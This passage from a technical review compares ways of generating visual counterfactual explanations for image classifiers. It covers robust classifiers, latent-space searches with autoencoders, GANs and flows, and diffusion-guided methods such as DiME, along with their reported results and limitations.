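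In July 2026, Oueslati and colleagues published a method that uses a vocabulary of attributes fixed in advance. Inside a diffusion model, they put a concept bottleneck, a layer that represents the image as a list of named attributes before the model continues. The attributes come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labels such as "smiling" and "young". To make a counterfactual, a user switches an attribute on or off, and the model redraws the relevant part of the face.

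Switching on "smiling" changed a separate classifier's decision for 97.9 per cent of the portraits. The edit is effective, but the explanation is almost circular, because it shows only that a smile detector responds to smiles. A list of attributes explains more when the decision is about something else, such as whether to hire the person in the photograph. Even then, the list can include only what CelebA's labellers chose to record.

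The model also reproduces the correlations in its training portraits. When Oueslati and colleagues asked for beards on women, which are rare in CelebA, the separate classifier detected a beard in only 1.3 per cent of the results, compared with 74.8 per cent for an older method. They present this as respect for the data, and it avoids implausible pictures. But an engineer who wanted to know how a classifier labels women with beards would get nearly unchanged portraits, whatever the classifier does.

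## The view that the classifier is at fault and should be trained to be robust

Methods that edit regions or attributes don't change the classifier, so its class boundaries remain a few brightness steps away from every photograph. Other researchers would rather move the boundaries. They point out that the same unrestricted pixel search that adds speckle to a picture of a building produces recognisable objects when the classifier has had adversarial training.

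Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, were the first to report this. They changed test images along the gradient that raises the training loss, keeping each image within a fixed distance of the original. For photographs the limit was an l2 length of 40, forty times as long as the perturbations used in training and enough to change a typical pixel value by a tenth of its range. The result often looked like a picture of another class when the classifier was robust, whereas a standard classifier produced what looked like a noisy copy of the original. The limit was the same for both classifiers, so the size of the changes can't explain the difference.

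### What adversarial training removes

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make the average loss L(x, y; θ) as small as possible. Adversarial training does the same for the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

min over θ of E[max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)]

Δ is the set of allowed perturbations, usually those of length at most ε in the l2 or l-infinity norm. The attacker approximates the maximum in the formula by taking several gradient steps on the pixels, bringing the perturbation back to length ε whenever it grows longer.

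Tsipras and colleagues use a small linear problem to explain why robust training removes the directions in which a tiny change can flip the classifier's answer. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95 per cent of the time and −y otherwise. Suppose there are also 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.04y and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all of them has a mean of 0.04y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the weak features. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.08 can shift the weak features' means from 0.04y to −0.04y, and accuracy then falls almost to zero.

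Under that attack, a weight w on a weak feature adds an average of (0.04 − 0.08)w = −0.04w to the score of the correct label, while the same weight on the strong feature adds (0.9 − 0.08)w = 0.82w. Adversarial training therefore drops the weak features and keeps the strong one. The resulting classifier is right 95 per cent of the time, both without an attack and under any attack smaller than 1. A counterfactual search typically has to move each feature by about 0.04 to change the standard classifier's label, which is too little to notice among noise of size 1, but it has to move the strong feature by at least 1 to change the robust classifier's label.

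### Drawing with a single classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the effect to make pictures. They used only a robust classifier and a search that raised the score of a chosen class, with no generator or penalty for unrealistic images. The search turned horses into zebras and apples into oranges, filled in missing patches of photographs, and turned rough sketches of animals into something close to photographs. It could also start from a blurry random image with roughly the colours of the target class. Their ImageNet classifier labelled only 45 per cent of photographs correctly, but the search still produced recognisable objects in many of the 1,000 classes.

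The pictures may contain features that people can't see. On a measure that rewards images for getting confident labels from another network, they scored 259, beating the 233 of BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. But on a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better, they scored 36.0 and BigGAN scored 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the mismatch to their samples being "essentially adversarial examples", which tend to transfer between networks. So even when people can see a zebra in a picture, something besides the stripes may have helped raise the classifier's score.

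One failed counterfactual would still have made a good explanation. A classifier was trained on horses and zebras using l-infinity perturbations, and the search from zebra to horse did not produce a plausible horse. The classifier appeared to associate horses with blue sky, which spoiled the image but would be useful for an engineer to know.

Adversarial training is not the only way to get the effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tried randomised smoothing, which replaces a network's output with its average over many noisy copies of the image:

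smoothed f(x) = E[f(x + noise)]

This average changes slowly as x changes, so one can guarantee that the label stays the same within a certain l2 distance. Kaur and colleagues trained the underlying network on noisy images but not on adversarial ones. The search, which estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies, again drew features of the target class. It tended to scatter fragments of the target across the picture at a noise level of 0.25 and to paint a single object at a level of 1. More noise also makes the classifier less accurate. The evidence is example pictures, but Kaur and colleagues chose many of the starting images and target classes at random.

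### Visual counterfactuals without a generator

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, turned these pictures into explanations. They wanted the classifier itself to learn which changes are meaningful, so that no generator would impose them. Instead of the nearest image with another label, they look for the image z within a fixed distance of x that gets the highest probability for the target class t:

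maximise p(t | z) subject to ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ ε

The search therefore continues past the decision boundary until it has used its whole budget. On a standard classifier, it still produces only fine noise, though the classifier's confidence is very high. Augustin and colleagues conclude that visual counterfactuals, by which they mean those found by searching over pixels, require a robust classifier.

After ordinary adversarial training, classifiers were still highly confident about some images that showed no features of any of their classes. Augustin and colleagues added a term to the training objective so that the classifier would learn to give every class the same probability on unrelated images, even when those images were perturbed to raise its confidence. On CIFAR-10, the resulting classifier got 93.5 per cent of unaltered images right and 70.5 per cent under perturbations of l2 length 0.5,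 compared with 96.2 and 0 per cent for their standard classifier. Its counterfactuals showed pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer, and such features began to appear at an l2 distance of 1. Plain adversarial training produced very similar pictures on CIFAR-10, so the added term mainly improves the classifier's confidence estimates. On larger photographs, the counterfactuals often had misaligned features that showed they were artificial.

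Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, found that using an l2 budget also changes the background, far from the object. The l1 norm instead concentrates the changes, giving single pixels extreme colours. They chose the l1.5 norm, which raises the size of each change to the power 1.5, adds up the results, and raises the sum to the power 2/3.

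The reason for the compromise is visible in the best step on a locally linear score. For an lp norm with p above 1, the step changes each pixel value in proportion to

|gradient|^(1/(p − 1))

until the value reaches 0 or 1. With p = 2 the exponent is 1, so a pixel value with twice the gradient changes twice as much. With p = 1.5 the exponent is 2, and it changes four times as much. As p approaches 1 the exponent grows without limit, and nearly all the change goes to the few values with the largest gradients.

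Boreiko and colleagues showed 18 machine learning researchers counterfactuals for 94 images and asked which of three descriptions fitted each one. The percentages are how often the researchers chose each description.

| Norm | Realistic | Adds meaningful features of the target class | Subtle but understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| l1.5 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| l2 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

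So the choice of distance matters, as Wachter and colleagues claimed, but only once the classifier is robust. When Boreiko and colleagues ran the l1.5 search on a standard network, it reached high confidence in the target class without adding any of that class's features. Even with the best norm, most of the pictures still look unrealistic, even to volunteers who work in the field.

The method also uncovered unexpected mistakes. When the target was "granny smith", the search kept adding marks that resembled text. Boreiko and colleagues checked the training photographs of these apples and found watermarks on 90 of 1,300, 53 of them from the same picture agency. When the original was a coral reef, the search drew a shark if the target was "tiger shark" but a grid if it was "white shark", because many training photographs of white sharks include the bars of a diver's cage. The counterfactuals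 with text and a grid are the kind Wachter and colleagues had in mind, since each exposes a feature that should not have affected the decision.

### Why the gradients of robust classifiers look meaningful

Researchers call gradients that point towards visible features of a class perceptually aligned. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain them using the data manifold. At any image on the manifold, the gradient has a part that runs along the manifold and an off-manifold part at right angles to it. Small random noise with variance σ² in every direction produces a mean squared change in the output of σ²‖gradient‖², while noise restricted to the off-manifold directions produces σ²‖off-manifold part‖². The second divided by the first is therefore the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. If that share is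 a tenth, the other nine tenths lies along the manifold, and a search that follows the gradient will mostly make changes of the kind that occur in real images.

The perturbations in robust training can point in any direction, so it isn't obvious why it should reduce the classifier's sensitivity off the data manifold in particular. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart but none off it, so a penalty on the whole gradient removes the off-manifold part first. They present this as an argument, not a proof.

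To test it, they trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training, each at many strengths. They estimated the manifold's directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. With little or no robust training, the classifiers were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than on it. As the training grew stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity hardly changed. Beyond a certain strength, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

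Srinivas and colleagues also compared the classifiers' gradients with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the same image to make it more probable. The two were most alike at intermediate strengths of robust training, where the classifiers were still accurate, so more robustness doesn't always give better explanations. Boreiko and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-10. Training with perturbations of l2 length 0.1 was too weak to produce realistic counterfactuals, lengths from 0.25 to 0.75 worked about equally well, and a length of 1 brought back artefacts.

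A gradient can lie on the manifold and still point at something irrelevant, such as the background. Srinivas and colleagues therefore added a letter A to images of handwritten digits as a distractor. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

Their account is hard to reconcile fully with the useful non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. An autoencoder would probably discard many of those features as off-manifold. Removing them would then reduce accuracy somewhat, which contradicts the idea that the classifier does not need them.

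Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the connection in reverse. They trained classifiers on unperturbed images only, and added a penalty that grows as the angle between each class's gradient and a chosen target direction widens:

loss = classification loss + λ · Σ over classes (1 − cosine of the angle)

Their best target directions came from a diffusion model. The model predicts how to make a noisy image more like a cat when given the label "cat", and more like images in general when given no label. Subtracting the second prediction from the first leaves the direction that adds only what is specific to cats. They also tried cruder directions, including the one from the training image to a single arbitrary picture of the class.

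| Training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | l2 length 0.5 | l2 length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients aligned with a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 30.43% |
| Gradients aligned with one arbitrary image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | not reported |
| Adversarial, l2 length 0.5 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 18.81% |

The classifiers with aligned gradients became robust without being trained on adversarial examples. Raising λ made the search's edits look more like the target class and the classifiers more robust. But using one arbitrary image per class as the target direction provided most of the benefit at length 0.5, so much of the robustness doesn't seem to depend on how realistic that direction is. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell by about 15 percentage points, twice the loss from adversarial training.

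In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and van Deursen (2026) make good explanations the goal of training. They generate counterfactuals while the model trains and adjust it to bring what it learns closer to explanations that are plausible (consistent with the data) and actionable (limited to features that can change). They report that the trained models give better counterfactuals and are also more robust, which agrees with the findings of Ganz and colleagues.

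### Where robust classifiers still disagree with people

Results like these suggest that a robust classifier's boundaries lie roughly where people would draw them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for counterexamples. They took four of the strongest robust ImageNet classifiers, two at a time, and searched the latent space of BigGAN for pictures that the two classifiers would label differently with high confidence, for example as a lion and a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgements for each of 1,008 pictures.

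Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85 per cent of the time. The classifiers' figures had to average about 50 per cent, because the two classifiers in a pair disagreed about every picture, so exactly one of them could match any given answer. These figures show only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

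Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues did not use to make the pictures. On average, these agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. A search on a robust classifier could therefore cross a boundary that most people would place elsewhere and return a clear picture with a label they would reject.

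### The cost in accuracy

In the linear problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust classifier lost almost 5 points of accuracy, and better training could not have avoided a loss. They prove that any classifier with at least 99 per cent accuracy on that problem gets at most 19 per cent right under attack. Photographs may not behave the same way, but robust classifiers of photographs are also less accurate.

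In 2026 Bunzel measured the loss of accuracy by comparing the classifiers on the RobustBench leaderboard with standard ones of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet the robust classifiers were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. On CIFAR-10 the gap was 7.6 points for classifiers trained against changes of up to 8/255 and 3.5 points for those trained against l2 perturbations of length 0.5. On CIFAR-100 it was 17.5 points, or 14.0 counting only exact matches of design. The ten most robust ImageNet classifiers had an average accuracy of 77.9 per cent, 13 points below the best standard classifier, though much of that gap comes from differences in design and training data.

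Explanations may need less robustness than security does. Augustin and colleagues recommend a CIFAR-10 classifier that was trained with perturbations of length 0.25 on the dataset's own images and lost only 2.6 points of accuracy. *MAGIC* (2022) likewise uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against small perturbations, which stays accurate and can still guide a search that generates images. The loss of accuracy has been larger on ImageNet, where the classifier that Boreiko and colleagues used for sparse counterfactuals got 57.5 per cent of photographs right, against 76.0 per cent for a standard network of the same design.

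### Explaining one classifier with another

A more basic objection is that adversarial training produces a different classifier. If the classifier in use labels cars partly by a faint texture, a counterfactual made with a robust version might instead add wheels to a picture of a building. The new picture would be easy to understand, but it would explain the robust version's decision, not the decision of the classifier in use. Tsipras and colleagues give this objection some support by arguing that robust and standard classifiers learn fundamentally different features.

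The simplest reply is to deploy the robust classifier, so that the explanation and the decision come from the same network. If people have to check the classifier's decisions, this may be worth losing 3 percentage points of accuracy, but probably not 18.

Another reply is to keep the standard classifier and use the robust one only to guide the search. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) steers a diffusion model with a robust classifier, but to produce better images rather than to explain a second classifier. To explain the standard classifier, the engineer would still have to run it on the edited image to see whether its label also changes.

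Boreiko and colleagues ran a stricter check of this kind. After the robust classifier had led them to the picture agency's watermark, they added it to ordinary test photographs and ran two standard classifiers on them. For a ResNet-50, the share of "granny smith" labels that were correct fell from 90.3 to 53.2 per cent. Its accuracy on all classes also fell by almost 14 points, so general confusion may explain part of the drop. The effect was more specific to "granny smith" in a much larger network, whose overall accuracy fell by only 2.5 points while the share of its "granny smith" labels that were correct fell from 90.3 to 68.3 per cent.

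A counterfactual from a robust classifier can suggest a hypothesis about a standard one, which an experiment on real photographs can then confirm. But this method can find only features that the robust classifier has learned. If the standard classifier relies on a faint texture that adversarial training stops a classifier from using, the method will miss it.

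## The view that the search must be kept to realistic images

An engineer who has to explain a standard classifier can leave the classifier unchanged and restrict the search to realistic images. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) give the usual argument in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*. A classifier trains only on real images, so training hardly constrains its scores off the data manifold. Most ways of changing the pixels lead off the manifold, so a search that follows the steepest direction will almost certainly leave it.

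They also argue that an explanation should show how the classifier treats realistic images. Suppose every circle in the training set is twice as large as every square, and the classifier has learned to tell them apart by size. A heat map could only highlight the shape, but a realistic counterfactual for a square would be a larger square, which would show that the classifier is mistakenly using size. To get realistic counterfactuals, they search over the codes of a generator instead of over pixels.

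### What the generator does to the gradient

Let g be the generator, so that the code z produces the image x = g(z). The generator's Jacobian, J, lists how fast each pixel value changes as each number in the code increases. If ∇ is the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the pixels, the chain rule gives Jᵀ∇ as its gradient with respect to the code. A step of size λ therefore changes the code by λJᵀ∇, and multiplying by J again gives the change in the image:

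change in image ≈ λ J Jᵀ ∇

A search over pixels would have changed the image by λ∇, so J Jᵀ acts as a filter on the gradient. It multiplies the gradient's component in each of a set of perpendicular directions by the square of the corresponding singular value of J. The singular value measures how far the image moves in that direction when the code moves by 1. If no change of code can move the image in some direction, the singular value is zero and that part of the gradient disappears.

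Suppose an image can change in only two directions, one along the manifold and one off it, with singular values of 1 and 0.01. Suppose also that the pixel gradient is (0.1, 5), so the classifier is far more sensitive to changes off the manifold. The filter multiplies the two parts by 1 and 0.0001, giving (0.1, 0.0005). The pixel search therefore moves the image 50 times as far off the manifold as along it, while the latent search moves it 200 times as far along the manifold as off it.

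If the score is locally linear and has to rise by 1, the pixel search moves the image by 0.004 along the manifold and 0.2 off it. The latent search moves it by 8 along the manifold and 0.04 off it, so most of the change is a realistic edit. The filter reduces the movement off the manifold but not the classifier's sensitivity to it. The score still rises by 5 for each unit of that movement, so the 0.04 units contribute 0.2, a fifth of the whole rise.

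### Searches with autoencoders

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, used a variational autoencoder as the generator. Its decoder turns codes into images, and its training makes nearby codes produce similar images. The search starts from the code of the original and minimises

distance(x, g(z)) + λ · loss(f(g(z)), target)

This is Wachter's objective, except that the search adjusts z. The intermediate images can also be informative. As the search changed a handwritten 5 into a 7, the images already looked like a 7 while the classifier still labelled them 8.

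Joshi and colleagues used the method to look for bias in two classifiers of hair colour. They trained one on all the black-haired and blond people in CelebA, and the other only on black-haired men and blond women. The search then changed each person's hair colour, and a separate network judged whether the person's gender had also changed. It had in 17 per cent of the pictures for the first classifier and 43 per cent for the second. For blond women, the figures were 5 and 50 per cent.

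The comparison detects the bias, but the first classifier's results are harder to interpret. Its counterfactuals changed the gender of 46 per cent of the black-haired men. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so the classifier or the autoencoder may have learned to associate blond hair with women.

In *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019) adapted the method to advise people whom a classifier has rejected. Ideally, the advice would be the profile closest to the person's own that the classifier approves and whose probability in the data exceeds some minimum. Since nobody knows that probability, their algorithm, REVISE, instead searches an autoencoder's codes until the decision changes.

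On credit records, REVISE sometimes proposed impossible profiles. For one client, the most recent bill was 2,060 but the largest bill of the last six months was 1,549. In another example, both the latest bill and the latest payment exceeded their six-month maximums. Joshi and colleagues point out the first contradiction and suggest searching over the data directly, with explicit constraints. The autoencoder had learned roughly which values occur together, but not the rule that a maximum can't be smaller than any of the values it covers.

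### A generator trained on the classifier's output

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) used a generative adversarial network (GAN) in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*. A GAN trains one network, the discriminator, to distinguish generated images from real ones, and another, the generator, to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

Their generator receives the code of a photograph and a target for the classifier's probability. Raising the target in equal steps produces a series of pictures that crosses the decision boundary. During training, the discriminator penalizes unrealistic pictures, and a second penalty applies when the classifier's probability misses the target. Two further penalties help preserve the rest of the photograph. One applies when a request for no change doesn't return the original, and the other when a change followed by its reverse doesn't.

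Once trained, the generator needs no search and no further access to the classifier, but each new classifier needs a new generator. *DISSECT* (2021) adds that the method finds only one way to switch the classifier's decision. If either glasses or a different hairstyle would switch it, the user sees at most one of them.

### Getting past the obvious explanation

If a classifier detects smiles, these methods tend to explain it by adding or removing a smile. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, call such explanations trivial, because an engineer who is looking for faults learns nothing from them. Their method, DiVE, searches for several changes of code at once, ε₁, ε₂ and so on. Its objective has three parts:

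- a loss for missing the target output;
- the l1 size of the change, in both the image and the code;
- a penalty that grows as the changes point in more similar directions.

The generator is a variational autoencoder whose training encourages each number in the code to control a separate property. To avoid trivial explanations, Rodríguez and colleagues estimate how strongly each of these numbers influences the classifier. They use the Fisher information matrix,

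F = E[∇ ln p(y | z) · ∇ ln p(y | z)ᵀ]

where the gradients are with respect to the code. Each diagonal entry is the average squared effect of one number on the log probability, and the other entries show which numbers act together. The best version of DiVE uses the matrix to sort the numbers into groups and lets each explanation change only one group. If the numbers that control the smile fall into one group, the other explanations have to change something else.

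They compared the methods on a classifier that predicts whether a face is young. An explanation counted as non-trivial if the classifier's prediction changed but the prediction of a separate network, trained on a larger collection of faces, did not.

| Method | Attributes changed per explanation | Non-trivial explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive exaggeration | 3.74 | 5.1% |
| xGEMs with DiVE's network design | 6.92 | 18.6% |
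| xGEMs with DiVE's generator | 6.70 | 34.6% |
| DiVE | 4.81 | 43.5% |
| DiVE with grouped codes | 4.58 | 51.1% |

A better generator alone nearly doubled the score of xGEMs. (Rodríguez and colleagues write that the last version of DiVE changes the fewest attributes, but by their own figures progressive exaggeration does.)

This test can't show that DiVE found a visible feature on which the classifier wrongly relies, although some of the example pictures suggest that it did. A picture passes if the classifier changes its label and a more reliable judge keeps the old one, which is close to Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example. Adding speckle to the original photograph would usually produce a picture that passes, even though it changes no visible attributes.

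Another of their experiments is more informative because they knew what the explanations should reveal. They deliberately biased a smile classifier by training it on smiling men and unsmiling women. Based on the bias they measured in the classifier, 75 per cent of the counterfactuals that add a smile should also change the person's gender, as should 67 per cent of those that remove one. Progressive exaggeration, xGEMs and DiVE all understated this bias, changing gender in only 12 to 29 per cent of the counterfactuals that added a smile and 33 to 36 per cent of those that removed one.

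### Invertible generators

An autoencoder loses part of the image when it compresses it. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this with a normalizing flow, a generator made entirely of invertible steps. Every image then has exactly one code, with as many numbers as the image itself, and decoding that code returns the original. The researchers call the results diffeomorphic counterfactuals, after the mathematical term for a smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

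The flow assigns the image x the probability density

q(x) = q_code(z) · |det(∂z/∂x)|

where z is the code of x and q_code is a standard bell curve in each coordinate. The determinant accounts for how much the flow stretches or squeezes space around the image. Training makes the density of real images as high as possible.

A flow gives every possible image a code, including the speckled building, so no directions are missing. It can therefore filter the gradient only if its singular values off the manifold are very small. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that this is true of a well-trained flow. Suppose real images fill a thin layer of thickness δ around the manifold. The flow must fit nearly all of its bell curve into that layer. About 95 per cent of a bell curve lies within a range 4 units wide, so if the layer is 0.04 thick, the flow must shrink distances in that direction by a factor of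 about 100. That gives a singular value of 0.01, as in the two-dimensional example. As δ goes to zero, so does the part of each step that leads off the manifold.

Their second theorem covers autoencoders and GANs, and makes the stronger assumption that the generator can produce every image on the manifold. Directions that have no code drop out completely, and the others shrink as before. Both theorems describe a limit, but real images contain some noise, so their layer has some thickness. Neither theorem gives the size of the off-manifold movement at a given thickness.

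The first experiment used data on a helix in three-dimensional space, so that the distance to the manifold could be measured exactly. The upper half of the helix was one class and the lower half was the other. Across 1,000 successful searches of each kind, the median distance from the helix was 2.34 for the ordinary search and 0.01 for the search over codes.

They then ran both searches on images until the classifier was 99 per cent confident in the target class. The latent search turned handwritten 4s into 9s by closing the gap at the top, and kept the slant and thickness of the strokes. It made hair blond while leaving the face nearly unchanged, and enlarged the heart in healthy chest X-rays. For a network that counts pedestrians in a shopping mall, it added people at the edges or over dark areas. The pixel search fooled the same networks by adding noise.

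Separately trained models agreed with the new labels more often after the latent search than after the pixel search, and the ten real images most similar to each counterfactual came from the target class more often. The researchers also trained one autoencoder only on the target class and another only on the original class, then divided the first one's error in rebuilding the counterfactual by the second one's. For digits, this ratio averaged 2.25 for the original images, 1.60 after the pixel search and 1.06 after the latent search. At 1.06, the autoencoder for 4s still rebuilt the new 9s about as well as the autoencoder for 9s did, so the edits seem to stop roughly halfway between the classes. For faces, the ratio was 1.16 for the original images, 1.14 after the pixel search and 0.81 after the latent search.

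The codes also supply what Freiesleben thought would be necessary, a distance that is large for some invisible changes. In the two-dimensional example, moving the image 0.2 off the manifold requires changing the code by 20, while the visible edit requires a change of only about 9. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in faces, where adversarial examples were very close to the originals in pixels but further from them in code than the counterfactuals were.

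This may explain one result of their comparison with REVISE, which differs from their method mainly in penalising distance from the original image. A heavier penalty kept the image more similar to the original, but a separately trained classifier then assigned the new label less often. Measuring that distance in pixels probably favours the changes the generator is supposed to prevent.

Flows need a lot of memory because every layer has to be as large as the image. For portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, Dombrowski and colleagues switched to a GAN. They shrank each portrait to 64 by 64 before classifying it, so most of the fine detail in the counterfactuals never reached the classifier. Researchers are still developing related generators for this purpose. *LeapFactual* (2025) and *CounterFlow* (2026) use flow matching, which trains a network to gradually turn random noise into realistic images.

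### Listing what the edit changed

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, also run an attack on the code, with no distance term:

z ← z + η · (gradient of f(g(z)) with respect to z)

The search stops as soon as the score reaches its target. They present it as the first counterfactual method to copy the repeated gradient steps of an attack, but Dombrowski and colleagues use the same update. Goldwasser and Hooker's new contribution is a way to describe the result in words. For each attribute a that people have labelled in the data, such as lipstick or glasses, they train a simple model h_a to predict the attribute from the code. The attribute's importance is the change in that prediction:

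importance of a = h_a(new code) − h_a(old code)

If the predicted probability of lipstick falls from 0.9 to 0.2, lipstick gets a score of −0.7. To describe the classifier as a whole, they combine the scores from many images, reversing the sign when the search lowered the classifier's output. Across 100 CelebA portraits for each classifier, makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows were among the main features associated with looking young, attractive or female.

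The list saves an engineer from inspecting hundreds of pictures, but it can include only attributes that have labels. One search changed a person's predicted gender by shortening their hair, but CelebA has no label for hair length, so the haircut didn't show up in the scores. The formula for importance also doesn't include the classifier. If the generator usually removes lipstick when it adds a beard, lipstick gets a high score even if the classifier ignores it.

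Another recent method dispenses with the gradient search. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) first approximates the classifier with a linear score w·z on the codes. To reverse that score by changing a single property, whose direction in the space of codes is v, it adds

−2 (w·z / w·v) · v

The new score is then exactly −w·z. This takes one calculation, but the edit becomes huge if the property barely affects the linear score. The calculation also guarantees a change only in the linear approximation's score, not in the classifier's.

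### Errors that come from the generator

Unless the generator is invertible, encoding and decoding an image changes it before the search begins. Goldwasser and Hooker show three portraits in which this step alone altered the profile, the eyes or the hair. Dombrowski and colleagues' GAN failed to reproduce a raised arm and changed patterned backgrounds. An engineer who compares the counterfactual with the original photograph could mistake these changes for part of the explanation. A fair comparison uses the decoded version of the original, once the engineer has checked that the classifier still gives it the original label.

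The autoencoder's reconstruction error can be much larger than the edit. When Joshi and colleagues varied the weight of REVISE's distance term from 0.00001 to 10 on the credit records, the average change in the code grew about seventyfold, but the average distance between the original and proposed records stayed between 3,607 and 3,608. Most of that distance probably came from the autoencoder's failure to reproduce the records.

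Autoencoders also tend to blur images. If training penalises errors pixel by pixel and the code doesn't record where each strand of hair lies, the autoencoder minimises its expected error by averaging the possibilities. Rodríguez and colleagues reduced the blur by instead comparing the internal activity that images produce in another trained network. This improved DiVE's score for the smile classifier from 55.9 to 29.4 on a measure of how far the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones. Progressive exaggeration scored 35.8. Dombrowski and colleagues consider the measure uninformative for searches over codes, because it mostly reflects the quality of the generator. DiVE's improvement supports this view, since it came from a change to the generator's training.

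Even a good generator can produce unrealistic images from some of its codes. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) notes that a standard decoder doesn't preserve the shape of the data manifold. If the manifold has separate pieces, as Brown and colleagues found for common image collections, a smooth path between two codes may cross a gap with no real images. The 2024 paper proposes measuring distances between codes through a decoder that also estimates its own uncertainty, so that the search follows the data.

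The last problem is that a generator may be unable to draw a feature that the classifier uses, such as a faint texture. The singular value for that feature is then zero, so the filter removes it from the gradient no matter how strongly the classifier responds to it. *Explaining in Style* avoids this by involving the classifier in the generator's training, but each classifier then needs its own generator, as with progressive exaggeration.

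## Diffusion models as a filter on the search

Autoencoders and GANs have to rebuild the whole photograph from a code before they can edit it, and they lose whatever the code leaves out. A diffusion model can start from the photograph with some noise added, so the coarse layout is still there when denoising begins. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) had also shown that diffusion models made better images than GANs and covered more of the variety in the data. In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) used a diffusion model to explain a classifier, to their knowledge for the first time. They also valued its steadier training and its randomness, which gives several explanations of one decision.

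Denoising has a further attraction for anyone worried about speckle. It removes faint, fine-grained patterns, and most adversarial perturbations are faint, fine-grained patterns.

### A clean classifier and a noisy image

To add noise to a photograph x, a diffusion model computes

z = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every pixel value. The photograph is untouched when α is 1 and gone when α is 0. To go back, a network takes the noisy image z and predicts a mean μ and a variance Σ for a slightly cleaner image. The model draws that image at random around μ and repeats the step until no noise is left.

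Dhariwal and Nichol steered this process towards a class y by shifting each mean along a classifier's gradient:

μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(y | z)

where s sets the strength of the push. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out that this can be interpreted as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier. It also notes that the classifier has to be trained on noisy images, so a ready-made one generally won't do.

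An engineer has to explain the classifier already in use, which has normally been trained only on clean photographs. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) explain in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* that there is no reason to expect sensible gradients from such a classifier on noisy images. Diffusion methods that use the classifier's gradient therefore need a clean version of the noisy image to use as its input, and a way to carry the gradient back to the noisy version.

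### DiME: guiding the denoising

Jeanneret and colleagues' method, DiME, adds noise up to step 60 of a 200-step process and then works back. At each step it does three things:

1. It runs the diffusion model from the current noisy image all the way to a clean one.
2. It computes the gradient of a loss on the clean image. The loss is large if the classifier gives the target class a low probability or if the image looks different from the original.
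3. It divides this gradient by √α and uses it to shift the mean of the next denoising step.

Computing the exact gradient would require backpropagating through as many as 60 denoising steps, which takes too much memory. The division by √α is a shortcut based on the noising formula, in which a change of 1 in z corresponds to a change of 1/√α in x. Even with this shortcut, one explanation takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 runs of the network, close to the reported figure of about 1,800. If the label doesn't change, DiME starts again with more weight on the target class.

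In a search over codes, the generator's Jacobian filters the classifier's gradient before it reaches the image. DiME's shortcut omits the Jacobian, so the raw gradient adds its adversarial speckle to the noisy image, and only the later denoising steps can remove the speckle.

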